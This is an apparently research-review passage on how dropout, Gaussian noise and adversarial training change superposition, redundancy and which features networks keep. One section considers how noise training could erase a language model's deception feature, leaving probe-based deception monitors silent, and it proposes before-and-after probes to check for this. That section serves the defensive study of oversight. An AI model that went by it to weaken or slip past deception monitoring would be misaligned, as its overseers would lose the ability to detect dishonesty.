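The factor 1 − D comes from comparing dropout to an erasure channel, which loses some symbols but reveals which ones it lost. If a network never uses zero as a signal, any zero shows that dropout has removed a neuron. Giving up zero only reduces the capacity of a neuron with 256 possible values from 8 bits to about 7.994. Marshall and Kirchner also prove that no code can do better than 1 − D. The comparison fits a ReLU network with sparse activations less well, because most of its neurons are zero anyway and a dropped neuron looks just like an inactive one.

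Copying a feature protects it better when every layer restores lost copies. Suppose a feature has two copies, each with an independent 20% chance of being lost at each layer, and each layer rewrites both from whichever survives. The feature then gets through one layer with probability 0.96 and through ten with probability 0.96¹⁰, about 66%. With three copies, it gets through ten layers 92% of the time. If the two copies travel separately and no layer restores a lost one, at least one reaches the end only about 20% of the time.

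Copying a feature doesn't make neurons polysemantic, since each copy can have its own neuron. But copying takes many neurons, and codes that need fewer mix features. For instance, three neurons can store a, b and a + b, so that the third responds to both features. If dropout removes any one neuron, the next layer can recover both features from the other two, provided it can detect which one is missing. Copying each feature would take four neurons for the same protection. When a layer has few neurons to spare, dropout can therefore make polysemantic neurons useful even for features that would otherwise each have had their own neuron.

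The formula C(1 − D) describes what a good enough code could achieve, but gradient descent may not find such a code. To test whether it can, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and estimated how much information about the input reached each layer. The information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer, so a network can evidently learn some error correction on a simple task that requires it. The experiment did not identify the code the network used.

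### Does dropout make activations more redundant in practice?

Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in a larger network through its eigenspectrum, which lists the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a layer's activations from largest to smallest. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along one principal direction. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the eigenvalues fall quickly, which suggests a redundant code. The eigenvalues roughly followed a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^α. For α = −1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and for α = −2 it is a hundredth.

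The network was an autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild its input) for small photographs. Raising the dropout rate from 0 to 80% generally made α more negative. At 20% dropout, α stayed very close to −1, about the value that neuroscientists have measured in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. With more dropout, the spectra of later layers also looked more like a step, as they would if the network used some directions to carry information and left others almost empty.

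Marshall and Kirchner then showed the network a moving dot and projected the activations onto three random directions, which turned the sequence of frames into a curve. More dropout gave smoother curves, and the random projections explained more of the variation in the input, especially in later layers. A random projection is a crude linear readout, so this is some evidence that dropout made general properties of the input easier to read linearly. They also argue that the curves should become smooth once α falls below −1, because the sum of the eigenvalues then stays finite. Their derivation uses the size of the activations rather than their rate of change between frames, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

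In GPT-2 XL, an early language model, α was above −1 in every layer. GPT-4's descriptions predicted random projections best in the layers where they predicted single neurons worst. But Marshall and Kirchner did not vary dropout in that model, so these results don't show how dropout affects language models.

Poole and colleagues found the opposite effect on the spectrum when they trained handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU neurons each. They used dropout, Gaussian noise, or Gaussian noise whose variance grew with a neuron's average activation. All three made the activations less correlated and flattened the spectrum, spreading the variance over more directions. The two studies differ in task, architecture and training, and Marshall and Kirchner fitted α only to the 10th to 50th eigenvalues. It is unclear which of these differences matters. There is currently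 no good basis for saying that dropout generally makes activations more redundant.

The spectrum can't show how concepts are arranged on neurons, because rotating the activations changes that arrangement but leaves all the eigenvalues unchanged. Poole and colleagues also measured how often neurons fired, which does depend on the arrangement. With every kind of noise they tested, each neuron fired on fewer inputs and fewer neurons fired on each input. Dropout gave the sparsest first layer and Gaussian noise the sparsest second layer.

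The same dropout penalty can both make activity sparser and spread features over more neurons. For an autoencoder with a linear output layer, Poole and colleagues derive a penalty proportional to Σ_k (h_k‖c_k‖)², where h_k is the activation of neuron k. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the penalty because dropout doesn't change its activation. The penalty is therefore lowest when only the necessary neurons are active and they contribute evenly to the output.

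### Gaussian noise and ReLU neurons

Gaussian noise on the input produces sparse activity in a different way. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added isotropic Gaussian noise to images and trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to reconstruct the clean originals. They analyzed the effect of a ReLU on noise directly, without the Taylor expansion that leads to the Jacobian penalty.

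Let z be the value that a neuron passes to its ReLU when there is no noise. Input noise with standard deviation σ turns this value into a Gaussian variable with mean z and standard deviation s = σ‖a‖, where a is again the neuron's vector of incoming weights. The ReLU replaces the negative part of this distribution with zero, which gives a rectified Gaussian whose average is higher than the neuron's noiseless output. The shift is about 0.40s when z is at the threshold of zero, 0.08s when z is a distance s from the threshold on either side, and less than 0.01s at a distance of 2s.

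The average squared disturbance is much less symmetrical. A neuron at z = 2s is firmly on and passes on nearly all of the noise, with an average squared disturbance of 0.96s², while a neuron at z = −2s is firmly off and passes on only about 0.006s². (The integral that Bricken and colleagues print for the off case omits a subtraction and gives a larger value, but their conclusion still holds.) Keeping a neuron off therefore protects the output from noise very effectively.

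To see how this affects training, let η_k be the change that noise causes in the output of neuron k, and let r_i be the target minus the network's noiseless output at position i. The average squared error at that position is

r_i² − 2r_i Σ_k c_ik E[η_k] + Σ_k c_ik² E[η_k²] + Σ_{j≠k} c_ij c_ik E[η_jη_k]

where c_ik is the weight from neuron k to output i and E is the average over the noise.

Bricken and colleagues interpret each added term as a separate pressure on the network. The term with E[η_k] is largest for neurons near the threshold, so noise should push neurons to be clearly on or clearly off, far from the threshold. The term with E[η_k²] is much smaller for neurons that are off, which favours sparse firing. The term with E[η_jη_k] is large when two neurons respond to the noise in the same way, which favours specialised weights that pick out different parts of the input.

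The argument for sparse firing is the most secure because its term is never negative. The margin term depends on the sign of r_i, so the upward shift can also reduce an existing error. At the bend of the ReLU, the margin term corresponds to the residual-times-curvature term in Bishop's analysis.

The specialisation term is the most directly relevant to separating concepts. Its sum over all outputs is σ²(a_j·a_k)(c_j·c_k) for each ordering of a pair of neurons that are both firmly on, and almost zero if either is firmly off. Training can therefore reduce the term by making the two neurons' incoming or outgoing weights orthogonal, or by making the neurons seldom fire together. In the second case, the noise has little effect on the angles between their weights.

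### What happened in the experiments

Bricken and colleagues ran their main experiments with 10,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. The inputs were either raw pixels or 256 numbers that another network had computed from each image. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons fired on each input. The neurons' offsets all converged to about the same negative value, and their incoming weight vectors became nearly equal in length. As a result, each neuron was off by default, and roughly the same number fired on every image. No neurons were dead (inactive on every input) when this pattern emerged.

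When the network trained on pixels, many neurons also became detectors for edges or for small spots with contrasting surroundings, as in the early stages of animal vision. An explicit Jacobian penalty produced neither these detectors nor sparse activity, so the effect of noise on ReLU thresholds seems essential. Sigmoid and tanh neurons, which have no off state at zero, didn't become sparse either.

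After 800 passes through the data, Bricken and colleagues reduced the noise to zero over another 800, and the networks kept much of their sparsity. Among networks that learned to classify the images, 66% of neurons were active in the one trained without noise, 55% in the one trained with σ = 0.1, and 45% in the one trained with σ = 0.3. Both noise-trained networks classified 94.3% of validation images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the network trained without noise. At higher noise levels, removing the noise left some neurons dead, but this didn't harm reconstruction or classification.

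The pattern also appeared in small three-block language models when noise was added before each block's feedforward layer. At σ = 3, the share of active neurons in the three layers fell from 17%, 18% and 30% to 6%, 2% and 13%. The layers stayed sparse after the noise stopped, performance was not significantly worse, and there were no dead neurons.

There were exceptions. AlexNet, an older image classifier, was sparse after noise training mainly because many of its neurons had died, and its accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%. Reducing the number of dead neurons did not restore the accuracy. On the 256-number inputs, plain SGD with a low learning rate and large batches led to a solution in which about half the neurons fired and the offsets did not change. When noise was added before the second or third layer of a three-layer network, the weights and offsets before that point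 grew very large, which made the signal much larger than the noise. This cannot happen when the noise is added to the input, because larger incoming weights amplify the signal and the noise equally.

These experiments show that few neurons fire on each input, but not whether each concept occupies few neurons or whether each neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that fires on 2% of inputs could respond to ten unrelated things, each present in 0.2% of them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise might reduce polysemanticity, but did not test this. Their evidence on specialisation is mixed. Noise made the neurons' responses to random disturbances less correlated, but their incoming weights were less orthogonal to one another than the random-looking weights of the network trained without noise. Edge detectors look more specialised to a human observer, but these measurements don't show that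 they are better separated geometrically.

A separate toy experiment gives some reason to expect noise to produce purer neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that networks whose offsets started out negative learned more monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature. Performance usually suffered little, although some of the smaller networks did slightly worse. Gaussian noise also makes offsets negative, so it might have the same effect. But the experiment set the offsets by hand at the start of training and did not use noise.

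### Polysemantic neurons in a layer with room to spare

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that two features can end up on the same neuron even when training favours putting each feature on a single neuron and there are more than enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and identify regularisation and noise on the neurons as possible causes.

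The process is easiest to follow with a regulariser. Suppose a version of the toy model has n features and m neurons, where m is at least n, and is trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty favours storing each feature on one neuron. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. During training, the largest weights grow and the others shrink, until only one neuron still holds the feature. That neuron is determined mostly by chance, so two features have a probability of 1/m of ending up on the same one.

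If both features have weights of the same sign on that neuron, each activates the other's output, and training removes one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, so training leaves both features in place. The signs are opposite in half of the cases where two features share a neuron, so training should leave about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. With 256 features, that is 64 neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations over that range of widths agreed well with the formula.

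The two features on such a neuron have opposite directions, so they overlap even though the layer has plenty of unused dimensions. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel. Only one feature was ever active at a time in these simulations, so this cancellation never affected the loss. If features often occurred together, sharing a neuron would increase the loss and training would tend to separate them, so the formula probably overstates how many neurons such features would share. Still, the result of Lecomte and colleagues means that neither a wide layer nor pressure towards using few neurons guarantees one concept per neuron.

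### Why dropout singles out neurons and isotropic noise does not

The hidden layer of the toy model of superposition has no privileged basis, but dropout gives it one. As Mianjy and colleagues note for linear networks, rotation leaves the loss unchanged but changes the dropout penalty, which depends on how much each neuron carries. In the earlier example of two features of unequal strength, a 45° rotation lowered the sum from 2.5 to 2. A privileged basis means only that the axes matter, and every neuron may still be polysemantic in the best arrangement.

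Small experiments with the toy model show both spreading and concentration. In a version with two hidden dimensions and features that were each active 20% of the time, the feature directions were evenly distributed over all angles without dropout. At low dropout rates, they avoided the neuron axes, and above a rate of about 50%, they lined up with them. The effect was weak or absent when features were active more often. The linear theory is consistent with the behaviour at low rates, but in that theory, lining up with the axes can at best match other arrangements. The change at high rates must therefore involve the ReLU or the superposition of features, and nobody seems to have a good explanation for it.

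Isotropic Gaussian noise creates no such basis. Suppose that a matrix R rotates both the hidden vector h and a readout v. With noise ξ, the new reading is

(Rv)·(Rh + ξ) = v·(h + Rᵀξ)

Because the noise ξ is isotropic, its rotated version Rᵀξ has the same distribution. The average loss is therefore the same for every rotation R, at any noise strength and even if a ReLU follows the readout. Isotropic noise can still change the angles between features, but it cannot favour arrangements that line up with neurons.

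This argument requires more than equal noise strength on every neuron. Suppose the noise on each neuron is independently +σ or −σ. It has the same covariance as isotropic Gaussian noise, so linear readouts incur the same penalty. But a readout aligned with one neuron always receives a disturbance of size σ, whereas the diagonal readout (0.71, 0.71) receives 0 half of the time and ±1.41σ otherwise. If an inactive feature's reading is 1.2σ below zero, this noise never pushes the aligned readout above the ReLU threshold but pushes the diagonal one above it a quarter of the time. Such noise can favour features that sit on single neurons, much as the L1 penalty does, so it could also leave two features stuck on the same neuron.

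The table below shows the effects of each type of noise. The ReLU activation function gives a layer a privileged basis with or without noise.

| Noise | Spread over neurons | Activation sparsity | Alignment with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Equal load on every neuron in linear networks; in one non-linear model, neurons never specialise above a critical rate | Increased in a ReLU digit classifier | Creates a privileged basis; in small toy models, features avoid the axes at low rates and line up with them at high rates |
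| Gaussian noise on the input of a ReLU layer | Fewer neurons fire on each input; the number of neurons per concept is unmeasured | Usually increases with the noise, and largely persists after the noise stops | Basis comes from the ReLU; one concept per neuron is plausible but untested |
| Isotropic Gaussian noise on ReLU activations | Activations become less correlated; the number of neurons per concept is unmeasured | Increased in a ReLU digit classifier | Basis comes from the ReLU; effect on alignment is unmeasured |
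| Isotropic Gaussian noise on a hidden vector with no activation function | No preference | No pressure towards sparse activity | None |

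## Does noise reduce interference, or does it make the network drop features?

A layer can reduce interference by moving its feature directions further apart, or by representing fewer features and leaving more room for the rest. Anyone who wants to monitor deception needs to know which has happened, because deception could be one of the features the layer dropped. The usual measure of superposition in toy models, the number of features per dimension, cannot distinguish the two cases. It equals ‖W‖²/m, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions and m is the number of dimensions. A represented feature has a length of about 1 and an unrepresented one has a length near 0, so in two dimensions the measure is 5/2 for five features arranged in a pentagon and 4/2 for four features in two opposed pairs. The measure falls when the layer drops features, but it also falls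 when all the features get shorter and the angles between them stay the same, as happened in the linear model with isotropic noise.

### What a narrow layer leaves out

Networks leave features out even without noise. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with about 50 active on each input. In narrow layers, some features had lengths of about 1, and the rest, which the network left out, had lengths near 0. Wider layers represented more features, and layers beyond a critical width represented all of them.

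For n features with k active at a time, the critical width grows roughly as k ln(n/k). For the numbers above, this is about 265, times a constant that depends on the data. Leaving a feature out causes an average error that depends on how often the feature is active, not on the layer's width. Storing the feature causes interference, which decreases as the layer gets wider. When Guo and colleagues made some features rarer than others, narrow layers were more likely to leave out the rare ones.

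Noise adds a penalty to the loss for each feature the network stores. The earlier calculation implies that, in the toy model without its ReLU, the network drops a feature with variance c and a dimension to itself once the variance of the hidden noise reaches 2c. A feature that takes the value 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.09, so the network drops it when the standard deviation of the noise reaches 0.42. If the feature is active on only 1% of inputs, this threshold falls to 0.14. Halving a feature's strength also halves the threshold. Giving the feature more weight in the loss would help it compete with other features for room, but would not change these thresholds, because the weight multiplies the noise penalty as well as the rest of the feature's error.

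The feature vanishes only because the toy model uses the same directions to represent features and to read them out, so it cannot avoid the penalty by lengthening those directions. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026) finds a similar effect in networks that process sequences, where too much noise drives the strength of the learned filter to zero, but only when regularisation limits the size of the weights.

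### Dropout in the toy model

*Superposition and Dropout* reports a direct test that applied dropout to the toy model's hidden vector and gave the features exponentially decreasing importance. With five features, two dimensions and no dropout, the model arranged all five features in a pentagon when they were very sparse. With dropout, it still represented more features as they became sparser, but never more than two opposed pairs, so at least one feature was always missing. The features it did represent lined up with the neurons.

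The post's explanation is that dropout makes each feature's direction vary, so the network cannot pack features as tightly. The pentagon shows how this works. Place the five directions at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and let only the feature at 72° be active, with value 1. Without dropout, its own readout is 1, and its two neighbours at 0° and 144° each read 0.31, which a negative offset can remove. If dropout removes the second neuron, the correct readout falls to 0.10 while the neighbour at 0° still reads 0.31, so the strongest reading belongs to a feature that is absent. If dropout removes the first neuron instead, the false reading at 144° rises to 0.56. (These figures leave out dropout's rescaling, which multiplies all the readouts by the same factor.)

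Opposed pairs of features that lie along the neuron axes avoid this problem. Removing a neuron erases the active feature if it lies on that neuron, but never turns its direction towards another feature. This may partly explain why the surviving features lined up with the neurons.

The same post describes a larger model with 20 features in five dimensions. Dropout again reduced superposition when features were sparse, and the change from few to many represented features became much more gradual. Reconstruction was worse with 40% dropout than with none. With 15% dropout, both error and superposition were between those two levels. Longer training did not close the gap in performance.

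A poorly trained model might show little superposition because it has not learned many features. To check this, the experiment included a model without dropout whose training stopped once it performed as well as the dropout model. It still had much more superposition than the dropout model. Dropout therefore makes the model less accurate and also changes which solution it learns.

One exception occurred when features were active most of the time and differed in importance. The ordinary model left out the less important features, but the dropout model gave them short directions that overlapped with others. One speculative explanation in the post is that dropout already damages the important features and also makes overlap less harmful, because two features interfere fully only when dropout spares both. When all the features were equally important, the post found only reductions in superposition.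 *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model* also used equally important features and found a similar general trend, but at low dropout rates and some levels of sparsity, models with dropout packed in more features per dimension than models without it.

There is less evidence about noise that is equally strong in all directions. *SONI Selective Orthogonalisation via Noise Injection* mentions early tests in which the strength of such noise controlled the degree of superposition, but gives no figures for them.

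### Counting features in a trained network

Researchers know a toy model's features because they chose them, but they have to estimate the features of other networks, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature.

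Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used this method to define a number of effective features. Let p_i be the share of feature i in the total activation of the dictionary, added up over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. If the shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, F is only about 1.2, although the network still represents all four features. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the number of neurons and treat a result above 1 as superposition. In 100 toy models with 20 features and five neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with values they calculated directly from the models' weights.

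Bereska and colleagues then tested dropout on a task called multi-task sparse parity. Each input contains 12 bits, four for each of three tasks, plus three numbers that indicate which task is active. The network must determine whether the four bits for that task include an odd number of ones. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, at dropout rates from 0 to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points.

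The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout increased, by up to 50%, and it fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy more neurons, so the network has room for fewer features and drops the less essential ones. The effect of width fits this explanation, because a wide layer has spare neurons.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the toy model. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, and Bereska and colleagues did not compare networks with equal accuracy, so F may have fallen partly because some networks never learned the task properly. F can also fall without any feature disappearing if a few features take a larger share of the total activation. Bereska and colleagues did not identify which features the networks had dropped.

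### How redundancy can go with less superposition

The fall in effective features is compatible with the earlier finding that dropout encourages networks to store features redundantly and can make neurons more polysemantic. Redundancy concerns how many neurons carry each feature, while superposition concerns how many features share the available dimensions, so redundancy can increase while superposition decreases.

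Spreading a feature over several neurons doesn't use up more dimensions by itself. A feature spread evenly over three neurons has the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which leaves two dimensions free for other features. A second feature could use the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0), which is orthogonal to the first and normally receives no interference from it. But if dropout removes the first neuron while the spread-out feature is active at 1, the reading along (0.71, −0.71, 0) changes from 0 to −0.41, which interferes with the second feature.

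The network can avoid this by leaving such directions empty or by using them to repair damage. Either way, the layer holds fewer features. A sparse autoencoder can represent the spread-out feature with one dictionary direction, however many neurons it covers, so the extra neurons need not increase F. The network can then have more polysemantic neurons, more redundancy and less superposition at the same time.

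### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Random noise affects features indiscriminately, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input chosen to cause as much error as possible. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right output despite such changes. Researchers have studied its effect on superposition in more detail than the effect of Gaussian noise.

In the toy model, overlap determines how much damage an adversary can do. A perturbation δ of the input changes the readout of feature i, before the offset and the ReLU, by Σ_j (w_i·w_j)δ_j. The adversary gets the largest change by perturbing each feature in proportion to its overlap with feature i. If δ has length ε and the features have length 1, the largest change is

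ε√(Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²) = ε/√C_i

where C_i is the capacity share of feature i. This is ε for a feature that is orthogonal to all the others, 1.41ε for one of an opposed pair and 1.58ε for one in a pentagon. With n features, a random perturbation of the same length typically has an effect √n times smaller, so with 100 features the adversary does ten times as much damage.

The ReLU can further widen the gap between the effects of random noise and adversarial perturbations. A negative offset removes small amounts of interference, so much of the random noise never reaches the output, but an adversary can combine many small overlaps until their sum exceeds the offset. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer the intuition, without deriving it, that ordinary training minimises the average interference and adversarial training minimises the worst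 case.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks exploit overlap between features. They trained small classifiers with fewer hidden dimensions than classes and derived the most effective attack from the class directions. A standard search method found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction as the derived ones, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the hidden layer had a dimension for every class, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

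### Which features adversarial training removes

Gorton and Lewis trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The attacks were 10% as long as a typical input. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than models trained only on clean inputs. Gorton and Lewis compared overlaps directly in one pair of models, and the average interference between different features was about twice as high in the model trained only on clean inputs. The arrangements of features still looked strikingly similar in the two kinds of model.

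Gorton and Lewis also looked for the effect in ResNet-18, an image classifier, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions with less error. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because overlapping features are harder for a sparse autoencoder to separate. But the activations would also be easier to rebuild if the network had dropped features, regardless of the angles between the remaining ones.

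Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy model to track individual features, counting any with a length below 0.01 as dropped. Adversarial training made the model drop more features than ordinary training did when each feature was inactive on 78%, 80%, 88% or 90% of inputs. This is at least part of why the adversarially trained model had fewer features per dimension.

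In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training removed none at the two highest levels, so the model could represent all 100 features when there were no attacks.

This result is less surprising given the sizes of the attack and the features. The attack's length was again a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 with these data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack of length 1 could switch on 25 absent weak features at full strength. Strong features can reach 6, so the same attack changes them by a much smaller proportion. Weak features also matter little to the loss, since leaving out a feature with a value of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the squared error, compared with 36 for a feature with a value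 of 6. The experiment shows that the model drops features that are weak compared with the attack, but it shows little about how weak they must be.

Elimadi also argues that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps, because their normalised directions pointed towards those of other features, while the surviving features tended to form opposed pairs. But a vector shorter than 0.01 has almost no effect on the output, so its direction may be weak evidence of why the model dropped the feature.

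The 30 features that survived were still in superposition, because they had to share 20 dimensions. Their average capacity share can be at most 2/3, compared with at most 1/5 when the model represents all 100 features. Most of the room they gained came from dropping the other 70.

### When perturbations add features

Adversarial training can either increase or reduce the number of features. Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers against attacks of increasing strength, varying the number of classes and the size of the network. The number of effective features rose by up to 100% on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, with the largest falls mostly in early layers.

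Width also mattered. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it drops features.

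This pattern has exceptions. On three-class tasks, weak attacks during training increased the number of features and strong ones reduced it, which Bereska and colleagues could not explain. Some of the increases may reflect how they measured features, since their estimates combined clean and attacked images. Gorton and Lewis found that strong attacks raised the number of active dictionary features in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 per image to about 351. The gap between clean and attacked images in Bereska and colleagues' own counts ranged from negligible to large.

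A higher feature count does not necessarily mean more interference, because a wide layer may have unused dimensions for the new features. It is unclear whether random noise ever raises the count. In the sparse parity experiment, extra width reduced the loss of features under dropout, but dropout still did not increase their number.

Strong regularisation can increase interference by reducing the number of dimensions a network uses. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten classes and 384 dimensions under increasing weight decay. The number of principal directions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, fewer than the number of classes. The correlation between the overlaps of class directions and the effects of attacks on other classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Isotropic noise on a hidden layer with linear readouts acts as a form of weight decay, so strong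 noise might compress a representation in the same way, though Stevinson and colleagues did not test this.

### Could noise remove a safety-relevant concept?

In these toy models, the features most at risk of being dropped are rare, weak or of little use for the training task, regardless of how much they matter to people. Deception may be rare in a language model's training text, and recognising it may improve the model's predictions only slightly. If so, untargeted noise strong enough to reduce interference could remove the model's representation of deception before separating it from other features.

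This is an inference from toy models, and none of these experiments followed a concept like deception in a language model. Such a concept might survive training with noise if the model represents it strongly because many different predictions depend on it. A large model might also have enough spare dimensions to keep its rare features. But a concept can be rare and weakly represented during training and still matter a great deal in a few situations after deployment.

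Overall measures of superposition would probably not reveal the loss. Suppose a layer has 100 features with equal shares of the activation, plus a deception feature with a share of 0.1%. The number of effective features is about 100.3 and falls to 100 if the deception feature disappears. A probe-based alarm might also miss the loss, because it could stay silent both when the model is honest and when the layer no longer represents deception.

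Developers who add noise would therefore need to check whether the network still represents the concept. They could train one linear probe before the noise training and another after it, both on labelled examples, and compare how well the two separate deceptive from honest text with the noise switched off. The second probe may still work well if noise has only shortened the feature's vector, but no linear probe can recover a feature that has vanished from the layer.

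## How much capacity does separating a concept cost?

Suppose a training method gave deception its own direction instead of removing it. The layer would still have only m dimensions, so the other features would have less room. The size of the effect depends on whether we measure geometry, reconstruction or task loss. Geometry covers only the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them. Reconstruction is how accurately a readout recovers the features, which also depends on the type of readout and how often the features are active. Task loss is the network's error on its task, such as predicting the next word. One measure may change while the others barely do.

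### Two geometric limits

The first limit is that the capacity shares in a layer add up to at most its width m, as Scherlis and colleagues proved. There is a short proof. Let S = WWᵀ, so that the sum in the definition of C_i becomes w_iᵀSw_i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀSw_i)(w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i)

and therefore C_i ≤ w_iᵀS⁻¹w_i. Over all features, the right-hand side adds up to tr(S⁻¹S) = m. (If the features span fewer than m dimensions, the limit is that smaller number.)

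The second limit concerns overlap. For n feature directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n > m,

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

This follows from the first limit. Let T_i be the squared interference of feature i, the sum of its squared overlaps with all the other features. For features of length 1, C_i = 1/(1 + T_i). This is convex in T_i, so the average C_i is at least 1/(1 + T̄), where T̄ is the average of T_i. Therefore n/(1 + T̄) ≤ m, which rearranges to T̄ ≥ (n − m)/m. Shortening all the features by the same factor doesn't help, because the same bound then applies to interference relative to each feature's own strength.

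Shi and colleagues reach the same result through eigenvalues and show that total squared interference is smallest when the directions cover the space evenly, as in a regular pentagon. For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, which the pentagon meets because each of its five features has a squared interference of 1.5.

When there are many more features than dimensions, even random directions come close to this minimum. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so their expected total is n(n − 1)/m. With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible total is only about 4% lower than that. If a layer's features are already spread out about as well as random directions, no training method can reduce their average overlap much while keeping them all at full length. Training can only move overlap from some features to others, or drop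 features.

### Giving several concepts a dimension each

Now suppose that q concepts each get a dimension to themselves, and that all the other features keep their length of 1. The other n − q features have to fit into m − q dimensions. Putting these numbers into the bound gives a mean squared interference of at least

(n − q)/(m − q) − 1 = (n − m)/(m − q)

The numerator stays the same because each isolated concept removes one feature and one dimension from the shared space. The table shows the results for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

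| Isolated concepts | Room for the others | Mean squared interference, at least | Mean capacity share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 features in 20 dimensions | 4.0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 99 features in 19 dimensions | 4.2 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 90 features in 10 dimensions | 8.0 | 0.111 |
| 15 | 85 features in 5 dimensions | 16.0 | 0.059 |

Separating the first concept takes little capacity, but each later one takes more than the last. How much the interference matters depends on how rarely features are active. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, with value 1, a squared interference of 4 makes a feature's reading vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A squared interference of 16 doubles this to about 0.4, compared with a signal of 1.

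Isolating a few concepts in a wide layer uses very little capacity. With 4,096 dimensions, isolating one concept raises the bound by 0.02%, ten concepts by 0.24% and a hundred by 2.5%, however many features there are. These percentages assume that each concept is a single direction. If deception consisted of 400 separate features and each needed its own dimension, the bound would rise by 11%. The increase would be smaller if those features could overlap with one another and only had to be separate from everything else.

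A concept can also be partly isolated. In the 20-dimensional example, raising one concept's share from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the bound for the others to 4.1, which is about half the increase from full isolation (a share of 1).

Reading the concept along a separate direction v doesn't avoid the loss of capacity. For v to pick up no interference, every other feature direction must be orthogonal to v. The other features then lie in a space of m − 1 dimensions, just as they would if they were orthogonal to the concept's own direction, so the same bound applies.

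### Why more interference need not mean more total error

The bound on interference is purely geometric, and total reconstruction error can behave quite differently. Scherlis and colleagues note that when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C_i is the squared correlation between a feature's value and its reading along w_i. This is the fraction of the feature's variance that the reading explains once it is scaled correctly.

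When 100 features are spread evenly across 20 dimensions, the readings explain 20% of each feature's variance. If each feature has a variance of 1, the unexplained variance totals 80. Isolating one concept raises its explained share to 100% and lowers the average for the other 99 from 20% to 19.2%, so the unexplained total is still 80. Shi and colleagues show that no linear readout of n such features in m dimensions can have a total error below n − m, which is also 80 here.

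In this linear case, isolating concepts moves error from those concepts to the other features without increasing the total error. Mean squared interference quadruples when 15 concepts are isolated, but that figure is for readings at a fixed scale. A better-scaled readout shrinks the readings as they become noisier. Whether isolation is worthwhile depends on how important the other features are to the network.

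With sparse features and a ReLU, the readout can remove some of the interference. A good arrangement in superposition therefore loses less than the linear formula implies, so isolating a concept can add to the total error.

### Isolating one feature of a pentagon

The pentagon is an example of this extra loss of capacity. Its five features have capacity shares of 2/5 each. If one feature gets a dimension to itself, the other four have to share a line. A line has only two directions, +1 and −1, so only two of the four can have a direction each, as an opposed pair.

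A third feature on the line would have to point the same way as one of the pair. Suppose only one feature is active at a time and the model has no offsets. If the two features pointing the same way are equally important, their lowest combined error is the same as if the network had dropped one of them. If one is more important, dropping the other gives the lowest error. Either way, the line can do no better than hold two features, so two of the original five are lost. The capacity shares are now 1, 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, which still add up to 2.

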